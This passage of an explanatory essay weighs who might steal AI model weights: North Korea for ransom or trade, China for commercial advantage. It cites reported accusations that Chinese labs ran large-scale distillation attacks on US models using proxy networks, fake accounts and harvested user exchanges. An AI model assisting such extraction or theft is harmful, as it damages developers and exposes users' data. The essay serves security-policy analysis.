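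Ransom would suit the hackers better. They could demand payment for not publishing the weights, which would require neither AI chips nor a buyer. They tried something similar with Sony, emailing its executives to demand money three days before destroying its computers. A company could not check that the thieves had deleted their copy, so it might be reluctant to pay, but the possible loss is large enough that some companies might pay anyway. North Korea could also give the weights to a friendly state in return for money, fuel or weapons. Both possibilities are inferences from the regime's needs and past behaviour, but they are more plausible than the regime wanting to run its own AI business.

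### China's stronger motive

China could profit from stolen weights without a ransom scheme. It has far more computing power than North Korea, and it has companies that compete directly with the American developers. These companies could use a stolen model immediately or study it to improve their own.

American agencies say that some of these companies are already copying the abilities of US models by other means. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September the agencies accused six Chinese firms of using distillation on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a similar accusation by Anthropic, which said seven China-based labs had used proxy networks and fake accounts and had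 collected other users' exchanges with Claude.

If the accusations are true, Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models and will make an effort to hide how they get them. The North Korean cases above offer no comparable evidence, since those hackers went after cryptocurrency wallets and wages. But distillation is not theft of weights, and the accusations concern companies rather than Chinese state hackers. A lab that can learn enough from a model's answers also has less reason to risk a break-in. If American companies get better at blocking distillation, theft could become more attractive because it would be one of the few ways left to catch up quickly.

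People who press AI companies to improve their security now tend to name China as the threat. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that both companies were well below the level needed against "a highly capable nation-state actor like China".
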